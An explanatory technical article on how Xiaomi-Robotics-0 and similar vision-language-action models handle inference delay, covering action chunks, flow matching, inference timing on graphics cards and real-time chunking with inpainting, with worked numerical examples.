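# Asynchronous inference in Xiaomi-Robotics-0: how a robot computes its next motion while still moving

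## Why a slow model makes a robot pause or jerk

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is a neural network that controls a two-armed robot. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released it on 12 February 2026 as an open model, which anyone can download and run. It takes camera images and a written instruction and computes motions to carry out the instruction. In Xiaomi's own tests, the robot took Lego structures apart and folded towels. The network has 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Xiaomi, 2026). Because it is so large, one computation takes about 80 milliseconds, but the robot needs a new command every 33 milliseconds. The two simplest ways to handle this delay make the robot pause or jerk.

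### From pictures to motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on a very large set of images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In many of these recordings, a person steers the robot by remote control, and the network learns to predict what the person did next, a method called imitation learning. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a progression from early VLAs such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which generated actions one token at a time, as a language model generates words, to later ones that compute a stretch of continuous motion at once.

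The software sends the motors a new target, such as a position for the gripper, at fixed intervals called control steps. A much faster controller close to the motors drives the arm towards each target. A control step lasts 33.3 milliseconds on Xiaomi's robot, while several other groups use 20 milliseconds.

A model that takes 80 milliseconds to run cannot supply a new action at every control step, so Xiaomi's model outputs a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, each time it runs. In the real-robot setup described in Xiaomi's technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), each chunk contains 30 actions and covers one second of motion.

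But chunks were introduced to make robots succeed more often, not to compensate for slow models. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a small network that needed about 10 milliseconds per computation on a robot with a 20-millisecond control step, so it could have computed every action afresh. Across two simulated tasks, each with two kinds of training data, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400. They explained that each decision carries a small error, so a robot that decides less often accumulates fewer errors. Chunks also help when the training demonstrations contain pauses. If the human demonstrator paused before a grasp, a model that outputs one action from one picture has no information about how long the pause has lasted, and the robot may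 stand still indefinitely.

The claim that deciding less often helps is now in doubt. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of running a policy (a model that chooses actions) on 90 simulated household tasks. Choosing one action at a time from the current picture succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing chunks succeeded 89.2%. But choosing a new action at every step from a picture several steps old succeeded 94.0% of the time. Chunks did clearly better elsewhere, for instance on a hard tool-hanging task (75.2% against 51.6%), so they do have some advantage of their own. These results show that acting on an old picture, as a robot with a slow model must, need not ruin performance if the model has learned to predict that far ahead.

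### Standing still

The simplest way to run a chunked model is synchronous execution. The robot performs some or all of a chunk, stops, takes a new picture, and waits for the next chunk. *Action ControlNet* (2026) notes that this makes the motion visibly stop-and-go. The pauses also make the task take longer.

The added time depends on how long the robot waits relative to how long it moves. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, ran a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence this way. Their robot moved for half a second, then waited 76 milliseconds for the model and another 10 to 20 for the network connection, so it stood still roughly 15% of the time. When they added 200 milliseconds of artificial delay, which a larger model or a distant server might cause, it stood still more than a third of the time.

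Pauses waste time, and they also make the robot move differently from anything the model has learned from, because the people in the training recordings did not stop twice a second. Black and colleagues make this argument and have some evidence for it. With their own method, which lets the robot keep moving, the robot finished tasks sooner than with synchronous execution, even after they subtracted the pauses from the completion times. This evidence is indirect, since the two methods differ in more than the pauses. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) makes the stronger claim that pauses frequently lead to failures the robot cannot undo.

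An arm loses little by waiting if it holds its position when it stops and nothing else on the table moves. Black and colleagues call synchronous execution a reasonable default for such robots. It does not work for a machine that is balancing, throwing or catching.

### Switching in mid-motion

The alternative is asynchronous execution, in which the robot keeps executing the current chunk while the model computes the next one. In the naive form, the robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives, without matching it to the old one.

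Some of the new chunk is already obsolete by then. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with chunks of 12 actions and a computation that takes four steps. The model starts from the picture at step 5 and plans steps 5 to 16. While it computes, the robot performs the old chunk's actions for steps 5 to 8. So the robot skips the new chunk's first four actions and starts with the one for step 9.

This aligns the new chunk with the current one in time, but not in position. Suppose a gripper is approaching a horizontal bar, and the training data include routes both over and under it. At step 15, the gripper is level with the bar, 10.0 centimetres above the table, and the robot starts computing a new chunk, which will take three steps. The current chunk goes over the bar, raising the gripper by 0.2 centimetres per step. The new chunk happens to go under it, lowering the gripper by the same amount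 per step.

| Control step | Height in old chunk (cm) | Height in new chunk (cm) | Height the robot receives (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.0 | picture taken | 10.0 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 17 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 18 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| 19 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

At step 19 the target drops by 1.4 centimetres. The gripper had been rising at 6 centimetres a second, and the motors must now lower it at 42 centimetres a second to reach the target within a thirtieth of a second. In this example, the jump grows with the delay *d*, in steps, as 0.4*d* + 0.2 centimetres, so a six-step delay would produce a jump of 2.6 centimetres.

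Each chunk is fine on its own, but the new chunk's fourth action is meant to follow its first three, and the robot has performed three different actions instead. Where the demonstrators used two routes, the two chunks can follow different ones even when computed from nearly the same picture, because models of this type start each computation from random numbers.

Averaging the two chunks would steer the gripper straight into the bar, because the average of 10.8 and 9.2 is 10.0. Zhao and colleagues did use averaging to smooth their robot's motion, but in real-robot tests by Black and colleagues, averaging with 100 milliseconds of extra delay made the arms oscillate so strongly that the robot's protective stop triggered.

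The naive method works well enough when successive chunks agree, because the jump between them is small. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the jumps by having each model predict overlapping stretches of recorded demonstrations independently, then taking the gap at the switch from one prediction to the next. The gap was 5.6 millimetres for π0.5, the VLA that Black and colleagues used, and 15 millimetres for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA. Both exceed the safety limit of the robot in the study, which ran at 60 steps a second and was allowed to move 2 millimetres per step.

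They also ran π0.5 on the robot itself. When the robot switched chunks mid-motion instead of waiting, the number of actions over the speed limit rose from 9.0 to 21.0 in cucumber peeling and from 5.3 to 14.8 in writing on a whiteboard. The success rate fell from 78% to 72% for the cucumber and stayed at 100% for the whiteboard. So a robot can often complete its task despite jumps of this size, at least when the task tolerates errors of a few millimetres.

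### Three separate faults

The jump is the most visible consequence of delay, but *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) distinguishes three consequences. Fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

- A break between chunks. This is the drop from 10.6 to 9.2 centimetres. It needs no change in the outside world, only two plans that disagree.
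- An observation that is out of date. If somebody knocks the bar at step 16, the chunk that takes over at step 19 contains no trace of it, because the model worked from the picture at step 15. That holds even if the two chunks join perfectly.
- Actions that nobody can correct once the robot has committed to them. The robot will perform the old chunk's actions for steps 16 to 18 whatever its cameras show, and after the switch it follows the new chunk just as blindly until another one replaces it.

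The last of these comes mostly from chunking, and delay adds to it. If the robot starts a computation every 15 steps, the first one to include the knocked bar begins at step 30. Its actions reach the motors at step 34, which is 18 steps (0.6 seconds) after the knock. An infinitely fast model on the same schedule would have responded at step 31. Starting computations more often would shorten the wait, but the robot would also switch chunks more often, and each switch can cause a jump.

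Together, these faults can severely reduce performance. Agouzoul tested the naive method with chunks of 16 actions in Kinetix, a simulator of fast two-dimensional physics tasks. With a delay of eight steps, the naive method solved fewer than 40% of the tasks. A method that corrects the actions at every step still solved over 90%, so the tasks were possible despite the delay. Xiaomi's delay is shorter, closer to two and a half steps, and the Kinetix tasks are much more hectic than folding a towel. The result doesn't show how much each fault contributed to the loss.

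### Why a jerk does lasting harm

A jerk may last only a thirtieth of a second, but it can leave the robot in a situation its model hasn't learned to handle. A model trained by imitation learns what to do in the situations its demonstrators encountered, and they moved smoothly. After a jerk, the arm may have a speed, position or grip on the object that appears nowhere in the recordings. The model still outputs a chunk, but its training doesn't ensure that the chunk is good, and a poor one takes the robot further from the situations in the recordings.

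Zhao and colleagues had a task in which this is easy to picture. One arm lifts a velcro cable tie, the other takes hold of its tail in mid-air, and the two thread it through a loop 3 millimetres wide and 25 long. An error of a few millimetres in the first grasp grows to more than 10 by the time of the insertion. The robot managed the lift in 92% of trials and the whole task in 20%. (These errors came from the model's own predictions and not from delay, but a jerk at the wrong moment would supply the same few millimetres.)

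Lazzati and colleagues analyze a model that chooses every action from the current state, with an average error of at most ε on the demonstrator's own path. They prove that in some environments its loss over *H* steps grows like 2^*H* · ε. If the model instead performs *k* actions from each chunk, and predicts the whole chunk about as accurately, the loss grows at most on the order of (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*) · ε. For 20 steps, the first factor is about a million and the second, with *k* = 10, is 121. The loss usually grows more slowly on real arms. When the commands are target positions that the arm reaches closely, it grows more like the square of *H*.

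Whether an error dies out or grows also depends on the system's stability, meaning its tendency to settle back after a disturbance. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) identifies stability as the main reason that chunks help. A sufficiently stable robot would recover from an occasional jerk. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested for this stability by adding a small error to an action and tracking its effect. Neither letting the rest of the chunk play out nor computing a new one reliably shrank the error, so the next chunk may not correct an error introduced by the last switch.

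### What Xiaomi released

In February, Xiaomi released the trained model, in a general version and in versions adapted to particular robots, along with the code to run it. On 27 April, it added the code for adapting the model to new tasks. A successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, followed on 16 July. Xiaomi (2026) presents its main advance as the larger amount of training data, with more than 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation.

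Xiaomi-Robotics-0 handles the delay by letting the robot continue its current chunk while the model computes the next. The model receives the actions the robot will perform in the meantime as the fixed beginning of the new chunk, so the new motion continues from the old one. This idea comes from Physical Intelligence's real-time chunking. A model that starts from recent actions can learn to simply repeat them, so Xiaomi also changed the training to make the later actions in each chunk depend on the camera images and the instruction.

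## How the model computes a second of motion on a consumer graphics card

The model takes 80 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 30 actions from camera images and a written instruction. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open vision-language model from Alibaba with about 4 billion of the system's 4.7 billion parameters, processes the images and the instruction. A much smaller diffusion transformer (DiT) then turns random numbers into actions. The large network runs once per chunk and the small one runs five times, which saves most of the computing time.

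### Reading the images once

Both networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer works on tokens, lists of numbers that each stand for a small piece of the input, such as part of a word or a patch of an image. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's numbers.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The layer computes three more lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. If an image patch of cloth has a weight of 0.7 when the layer updates the token for "towel" in the instruction, 70% of the information added to that token comes from the patch.

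The keys and values of the images and the instruction stay the same for the rest of the computation, so the software can store them in a KV cache (for "keys and values"). A chatbot uses such a cache to write its next word, but *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* generates no words when it controls a robot. Instead, the DiT compares the queries of its action tokens with the cached keys, so each future action can draw on the relevant parts of the images.

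The DiT has 16 layers and uses the cache from the last 16 layers of Qwen3-VL. Its own input is short: a token for the robot's current state, 30 tokens for the 30 actions, and one "sink" token, which stabilizes the attention weights. Each action token can draw on the images, the instruction, the state and the actions before it in the chunk, but not on those after it. (Xiaomi later narrows the view of earlier actions, when it trains the model for asynchronous execution.)

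### From noise to actions

The DiT generates actions by flow matching, which moves random noise step by step towards a sample that resembles the training data. Training starts from a recorded chunk *a* and a chunk of random noise *ε* of the same size, and mixes them:

*ã* = *τ* · *a* + (1 − *τ*) · *ε*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recorded chunk. As *τ* rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other with the constant velocity *a* − *ε*. The network has to work out this velocity from the mixture, *τ*, the images *o*, the instruction *l* and the robot's state *s*. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the squared error of its answer *v*:

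*L* = ‖*v*(*o*, *l*, *s*, *ã*, *τ*) − (*a* − *ε*)‖²

Xiaomi's report writes the target only as *u*, but the usual choice for this mixture is *a* − *ε*. Suppose an action is a single number, the recorded action is 0.6, the noise is −1.4 and *τ* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.15 − 1.05 = −0.9, and the correct velocity is 0.6 − (−1.4) = 2.0. If the network outputs 1.7, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Xiaomi picks low values of *τ*, which give noisier mixtures, more often than high ones.

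When the robot is at work there is no recorded action to aim for. The software draws random noise, asks the DiT for a velocity, moves the numbers a fifth of the way along, and repeats this until *τ* reaches 1. With five equal steps, each one is

new number = old number + 0.2 · *v*

A single full-length step would be faster, but when there are several good actions it would land on their average, which may not be a good action itself. For the gripper that can pass over or under a bar, let +1 stand for over and −1 for under, with both equally common in the recordings, and let the random start be 0.3. Pure noise contains no information about the route, so the network minimizes its squared error by aiming for the average action, which is 0. A perfectly trained network therefore outputs a velocity of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. A full step would land on 0, sending the gripper into the bar. A fifth of a step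 lands on 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24.

At *τ* = 0.2, a mixture of 0.24 is slightly more likely to contain a +1 than a −1. This shifts the average of the likely actions to 0.07, which changes the next velocity.

| *τ* before the step | Number before | Average of the likely actions | Velocity | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.07 | −0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
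| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.87 | 1.00 |

The gripper goes over the bar. If the random start were −0.3, the same steps would end at −1 and the gripper would go under the bar, so the route depends only on the random start.

Most of the movement in the table comes in the last two steps. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a real model, where the velocity stays broadly stable at first and changes direction more strongly near the end. Its method therefore replaces the ten steps with two, the first covering 70% of the way and the second the rest, which cuts the computation from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds. In the bar example, those two steps would end at 0.60, which matches neither route. But an even split between two routes is an extreme case, and a model may lose little by using two steps when the images show that only one action is sensible.

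### Where the design saves time

The images and the instruction stay the same in all five steps, and only the noisy actions and *τ* change, so Qwen3-VL needs to run only once. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) calculate the shortest possible running time of a VLA from the arithmetic and memory traffic it requires. One of their examples is π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which has the same two-part design and takes ten steps. On the RTX 4090, the card that Xiaomi used, they calculate 23.8 milliseconds for processing the images and language and 7.3 for all ten action steps together. If the images and language had to be processed again at every step, the total would rise from 31 to about 245 milliseconds.

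Xiaomi saves more on the small part. π0 runs an 18-layer action network ten times, which makes 180 passes through a layer. Xiaomi's 16 layers and five steps make 80. (The layers may differ in size, so the time need not shrink in the same proportion.)

Flow matching also saves time by producing all 30 actions together. Older VLAs generated one number at a time, so a robot with 14 numbers per action and 50 actions per chunk would need 700 passes through the large network. Jiang and colleagues put the time for this at 328 milliseconds on a B100, a data-centre chip, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for the flow-matching version.

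A long chunk takes hardly more time to compute than a short one. When Jiang and colleagues raised π0's chunk from 50 to 250 actions, the total time rose by only 11%. The chip spends most of each action step fetching the network's parameters from memory, and it has to fetch all of them no matter how many actions it computes. Xiaomi would therefore gain very little speed by predicting 10 actions instead of 30.

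The cache must contain information useful for moving a robot, but Qwen3-VL was originally trained on images and text. Xiaomi therefore pre-trained the model in two stages. In the first, Qwen3-VL learned to predict action chunks from about 200 million recorded time steps. It output several candidate chunks at once, and training corrected only the one closest to the recording, so the candidates could learn different routes instead of their average. Xiaomi mixed in more than 80 million samples of images with text to preserve the model's understanding of pictures. A version trained without these samples scored zero on all ten tests of that understanding. In the second stage, Xiaomi froze Qwen3-VL and trained the DiT from scratch with the loss above. From this stage on, the model omits the extra tokens that Qwen3-VL had used to predict actions, so they add no computation time on the robot.

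### Does it fit on the card?

The NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 is a desktop graphics card made mainly for games. The model has 4.7 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, its parameters take up 9.4 of the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, leaving plenty of room for the cache and other intermediate results. At 32 bits, they would take up 18.8 gigabytes and still fit.

That is enough to run the model but not to train it. Xiaomi adapts the whole network to a new robot with AdamW, a training algorithm that stores three numbers alongside each parameter: the direction of the next correction and two running averages. Together with the parameters, these take up 37.6 gigabytes even at 16 bits per number, so full training needs several cards, a larger card, or software that keeps some of the data off the card.

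The reported 80 milliseconds is plausible, judging by a rough estimate based on π0, a smaller model. Jiang and colleagues find that running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They calculate that π0, which has 2.7 billion, needs at least 31.1 milliseconds on this card, so Xiaomi's model, with 4.7 billion, would need at least 54. Real programs are slower than this theoretical limit. Jiang and colleagues found that a π0 program tuned for the RTX 4090, from *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reached between 73% and 83% of the possible speed. At that efficiency, Xiaomi's model would take 65 to 74 milliseconds. The estimate assumes that Xiaomi's images produce about as many tokens as π0's.

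### What the figure leaves out

Xiaomi's report gives the 80-millisecond figure without stating the image size, the numerical precision or whether Xiaomi compiled the model (translated it into faster code for the card). It also doesn't state how much the time varied, or whether the figure includes preparing the images and copying them to the card. The real-robot tests used three cameras, but the report doesn't state whether the timing test did too.

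Compilation can change the inference time severalfold. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, timed π0.5 on an RTX 4090 at about 250 milliseconds without compilation and 55 with it. The difference comes largely from the work the computer's main processor does to start each small program on the graphics card. Uncompiled π0.5 needs about 13,000 such starts to produce a single chunk, and the card often sits idle between them. Compilation merges many of these programs into fewer, larger ones. A related technique, CUDA graphs, records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single start.

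This overhead can matter more than model size. SmolVLA has only 0.6 billion parameters but requires about 26,000 starts. In a comparison of asynchronous methods, Agouzoul measured 405 milliseconds per chunk for SmolVLA on an RTX 3090, the previous generation of the card. SmolVLA is an eighth the size of Xiaomi's model but took five times as long, partly because the card was older.

The number of cameras has a smaller effect, which depends on the software. In tests by Ma and colleagues, going from one camera to three raised π0's computing time from 20.0 to 36.8 milliseconds in their optimized program, but only from 105.0 to 113.9 milliseconds in an unoptimized one, where starting the individual GPU operations took up most of the time. Larger images would also slow the model down, since doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches.

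Such gaps are common in this field. Waseem and Hassan checked 25 papers on speeding up VLAs and found only one that stated how it had run both the original and the faster version. But without these details, readers can't tell from the report how much faster the model could become.

### Thirty actions, at most 12.5 computations

A computation that takes 80 milliseconds can run at most 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 times a second, while the robot performs 30 actions a second. Only the lower rate limits how fast the robot can react, because new images affect the motion only through a new computation. Ma and colleagues call the density of a planned motion and the frequency of control "two totally different concepts". If software inserted extra points between the planned ones, Xiaomi's robot could follow 300 points a second, but it would respond no sooner to a slipping towel.

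The actual rate can also be well below 12.5 runs per second. For example, a robot that starts a computation every 15 steps runs the model only twice a second.

Whether this counts as "real time" depends on the definition. Ma and colleagues require each computation to finish within 33 milliseconds, so that the model can process every frame from a camera that takes 30 a second. Xiaomi's model is too slow for that and would miss at least 17 of every 30 frames. Jiang and colleagues regard 10 computations a second as acceptable and 100 as high performance, and Xiaomi's model narrowly reaches the acceptable rate. Waseem and Hassan require only that the new chunk arrive before the robot runs out of actions. If Xiaomi's robot requested a new chunk with 14 actions left, it would have 467 milliseconds, nearly six times what it needs.

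Xiaomi's claim is reasonable in this last, weakest sense. The robot never has to stop and wait, as long as it keeps executing the old chunk in the meantime. It may still be slow to respond to a surprise.

### Other hardware

Agouzoul uses estimates by Jiang and colleagues to calculate π0's delay on different machines, with control steps of 20 milliseconds. The RTX 4090 takes 31.1 milliseconds, which Agouzoul counts as one step of delay. The Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer small enough to build into a robot, takes 52.6 milliseconds, counted as two steps. These figures are optimistic because the running times are theoretical minimums and Agouzoul rounds the delays down. For a robot that can change course only at the start of a control step, the delays would be two and three steps. Xiaomi's 80 milliseconds equal 2.4 of its longer control steps, so its robot can start using the new chunk after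 three steps.

| Model | Hardware | Time (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | RTX 4090 | 80 | Xiaomi's measurement |
| π0 | RTX 4090 | 31.1 | calculated minimum |
| π0, three cameras, unoptimized | RTX 4090 | 113.9 | measured by Ma and colleagues |
| π0, three cameras, Physical Intelligence's software | RTX 4090 | 67.6 | measured by Ma and colleagues |
| π0, three cameras, optimized | RTX 4090 | 36.8 | measured by Ma and colleagues |
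| π0.5, compiled | RTX 4090 | 55 | measured by Waseem and Hassan |
| π0 | Jetson Thor | 52.6 | calculated minimum |
| SmolVLA | RTX 3090 | 405 | measured by Agouzoul |

Xiaomi's 80 milliseconds is a respectable result compared with the other measurements. Physical Intelligence's own software takes 67.6 milliseconds to run a model just over half the size.

Waseem and Hassan point out that the RTX 4090 is heavy and draws a lot of power, and that NVIDIA did not design it for robots. In practice it would sit in a computer near the robot. The Thor would fit on board, but its memory delivers 270 gigabytes a second, against about 1,000 for the RTX 4090. The slower memory affects the action steps most, which for π0 take 26.2 milliseconds instead of 7.3. If Xiaomi's model scales with size as π0 does, it would need at least about 90 milliseconds on a Thor.

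A robot can instead send its images to a more powerful computer. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a nearby B100 GPU on a fast wireless network would return π0's actions in 8.4 milliseconds, while a distant data centre reached over a mobile connection would take 273 milliseconds.

### Making the computation itself faster

Ma and colleagues cut π0's computing time with two cameras from 106.5 milliseconds to 27.3 without changing the model. CUDA graphs roughly halved the time. Replacing groups of operations with single, mathematically equivalent ones saved another 7 to 8 milliseconds. The rest came from smaller gains, such as tuning how the card divides up large multiplications and skipping most of the last language layer, since the action network uses only that layer's keys and values. They calculate that no program could run the model in under 20.6 milliseconds on this card.

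The speed was tested by having a gripper catch a falling pen. The pen falls about 30 centimetres, and the gripper must close at the right moment. It caught the pen in 10 out of 10 attempts, with a total reaction time under 200 milliseconds. According to the paper, a far simpler network could have learned the task, so the test demonstrates the system's speed rather than the model's skill.

Most of these techniques should work for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which also pairs a large network that runs once with a small one that runs repeatedly. The benefit depends on how many of them Xiaomi had already used. If the estimated minimum of 54 milliseconds is about right, better software could cut the 80-millisecond delay by at most a third, which would still leave it longer than one control step.

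A much smaller model can run faster still. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports inference times of 31.2 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, and 7.42 milliseconds with CUDA graphs and other software improvements. At that speed, the sensors, communication and arm are likely to limit the robot more than the model does.

Those other delays are larger than one might expect. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-VLA V2*, a follow-up to the work of Ma and colleagues, measured them on a robot with a common type of camera and a lightweight arm:

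- The camera takes the picture 55 milliseconds before the time it records for it.
- The image arrives 33 milliseconds after the recorded time.
- Readings of the joint positions are 50 milliseconds old.
- The arm trails its commands by 150 milliseconds.

The arm's lag alone is nearly twice Xiaomi's computing time, and no published inference time includes it. Yang and colleagues correct for the sensor delays by pairing each image with the joint positions from the same moment. They correct for the arm's lag by sending exaggerated commands, so that its actual motion ends up close to the intended one. Xiaomi matches images and sensor readings by their recorded times, 30 times a second. This can't correct an error in the recorded times, such as the 55 milliseconds above, though other cameras may have smaller errors.

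Yang and colleagues also ran their robot at up to three times the speed of the human demonstrations. At triple speed, Xiaomi's robot would execute 7.2 actions instead of 2.4 during the 80 milliseconds it takes to compute a new chunk, so more of that chunk would be out of date by the time it was ready.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an RTX 4090 can time the model using the parameters and code from February. Before releasing the successor, Xiaomi listed six versions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. One was the general pre-trained model, and the other five were for simulated robot tests. None was for Lego or towels, so outsiders could not repeat the real-robot trials with Xiaomi's own parameters.

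With the training code that followed on 27 April, users who had suitable recordings and hardware could produce such a version. Xiaomi's project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, demonstrated the code with a robot trained on 20 hours of recordings to put earbuds into their charging cases. The Lego and towel tasks had used 338 and 400 hours of recordings, respectively.

In the successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a DiT again generates the actions from the KV cache of a vision-language model. According to TechNode, Xiaomi announced on 5 August that it had also released this model's code, from training on real robots to deployment.

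## Making each new chunk continue from the last

When a computation starts, the actions the robot will perform during it are already set, because they are in the current chunk. In the example with the bar, the robot takes a picture at step 15, then performs the old chunk's actions for steps 16 to 18, which put the gripper at 10.2, 10.4 and 10.6 centimetres. The model can use these committed actions as the beginning of the new chunk and generate only what follows. Since they are taking the gripper over the bar, the next action should be near 10.8, not 9.2.

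The model can also use the committed actions to estimate where the arm will be when the new plan takes over, which the picture from step 15 doesn't show. But these actions contain no new information about the rest of the scene.

Physical Intelligence published this idea in June 2025 as real-time chunking (RTC). According to the company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), it had run its models synchronously until then, so the robot started each chunk from rest.

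### Computing in the background

RTC runs two loops at the same time. The control loop sends the robot the next action of the current chunk at every control step and stores the latest camera images. The inference loop runs the model, in a repeating cycle:

1. It waits until the robot has performed a minimum number of actions from the current chunk (25 out of 50 in the real-robot tests).
2. It takes the latest images and the actions still left in the chunk.
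3. It forecasts how many control steps the computation will take.
4. It generates a new chunk while the control loop carries on with the old one.
5. It swaps in the new chunk as soon as it is ready, skipping the actions whose time has passed, and records how long the computation really took.

The forecast is the longest of the last ten delays, so if nine were five steps and one was eight, the forecast is eight. Using the longest delay is cautious, because a forecast that is too short does more harm than one that is too long. If the forecast is eight steps and the chunk arrives after five, the new chunk's next three actions closely match the old ones, so the robot can switch without a jump. But if the forecast is five and the chunk arrives after eight, the robot has already performed three old actions that the new chunk did not have to match exactly.

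The delay cannot be longer than the time covered by the actions left from the previous chunk. With 25 actions left and a control step of 20 milliseconds, the robot can keep moving for half a second.

The forecast also has to include every delay between the camera and the motors, not just the model's. Black and colleagues measured these delays for π0.5, running on an RTX 4090 in a separate computer. The model took 97 milliseconds for both a stationary and a mobile robot, but the total was 109 milliseconds for the stationary robot and 139 for the mobile one. The mobile robot's smaller onboard computer took longer to resize the images, and its network connection was slower.

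### Filling in the rest

RTC generates each new chunk by inpainting, the technique image generators use to fill in a missing part of a picture so that it fits its surroundings. The committed actions are the known part of the chunk, and the model fills in the rest to fit them. Models that generate data from noise can inpaint without special training, so RTC works with existing VLAs that use flow matching.

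RTC adds a correction to each of the five flow-matching steps. First, the software takes the noisy chunk *A* and the network's velocity *v*, and estimates what the finished chunk would look like if the velocity stayed the same:

*Â* = *A* + (1 − *τ*) · *v*

It then compares this estimate with the old chunk *Y*. Each action has a weight *W*, which is 1 for the committed actions and 0 for actions that the old chunk doesn't cover:

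*e* = *W* · (*Y* − *Â*)

This error shows how far the estimate is from the committed actions, but not how to change the noisy chunk to fix it. For that, the software calculates how much each number in *A* influences each number in *Â*, and uses these influences to convert the error into a correction *g*:

*g* = *e* · ∂*Â*/∂*A*

Finally, it takes the step with the correction added:

new *A* = *A* + 0.2 · (*v* + *k* · *g*)

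The strength *k* depends on *τ*. It is 4.25 at *τ* = 0.2 and 0.8, and about 2.17 at 0.4 and 0.6. The formula gives infinity at *τ* = 0, so Black and colleagues cap *k* at 5.

The bar example works here too, with +1 for the route over the bar and −1 for the route under it. This time the chunk has two actions, which always follow the same route. The first is committed and takes the robot over the bar. Both actions start from a random value of −0.3, which would take the gripper under the bar without RTC. The table shows the second action, which has no counterpart in the old chunk.

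| *τ* before the step | Estimated final action | Velocity from the model | Correction | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 1.49 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The later action also goes over the bar, even though the software compared only the first action with the old chunk. The network's estimate of the first action depends on both noisy numbers, so the correction changes both. By *τ* = 0.6 the chunk is on the right route and needs no more correction.

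The correction pushes the new chunk toward the committed actions, but the two may match only approximately. Strengthening the correction does not solve this. Robot models take about five denoising steps, while image generators often take 100, and Black and colleagues found that with so few steps, a high cap on the correction's strength made the generated chunks diverge. Higher caps also made the motion jerkier, and in simulation a cap above 5 brought no further benefit.

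### Soft weights for later actions

The old chunk usually extends beyond the committed actions. In the real-robot tests, a chunk had 50 actions, and the robot had performed 25 of them when it began computing the next chunk. With a delay of six steps, it was committed to the next six actions. The other 19 were still in the old chunk, but the new chunk would replace them if it arrived on time.

RTC also uses these 19 actions, but with weights that fall off exponentially, so their influence on the new chunk is strong just after the committed actions and almost zero near the end of the old chunk. The last 25 actions of the new chunk have no counterpart in the old one, so the old chunk does not constrain them. Physical Intelligence explains that this encourages the model to keep to one strategy while still letting it react to new images.

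In simulation, RTC did somewhat worse without these soft weights, particularly when the delay was short. This makes sense because a single committed action may not show which way the robot is going around an obstacle, but the next ten actions probably will.

According to Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)*, the documentation for the version built into the open robotics library LeRobot, matching more of the old chunk makes transitions smoother but can make the robot less reactive. Users can choose exponential weights, linearly decreasing weights, full weight for the whole overlap, or no weight after the committed actions.

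### The backward pass

A computer runs a neural network by passing the input through the layers to the output. This gives the velocity, but not how each input number affects it. To find that out, the computer has to work back through the layers from the output to the input, which is called backpropagation. Training uses backpropagation to determine how to adjust the network's parameters. A robot normally doesn't need it after training, but RTC needs one backward pass in each of its five steps.

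On an RTX 4090, this raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. The extra 21 milliseconds are slightly more than one control step on that robot, so the method for handling the delay also lengthens it. The increase is only 28% because the backward passes go through the small action network and not the large vision-language model. The relative increase is larger for a model without a large part that runs only once. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* that RTC took about 2.6 times as long as the naive method on the small networks used in the Kinetix simulator.

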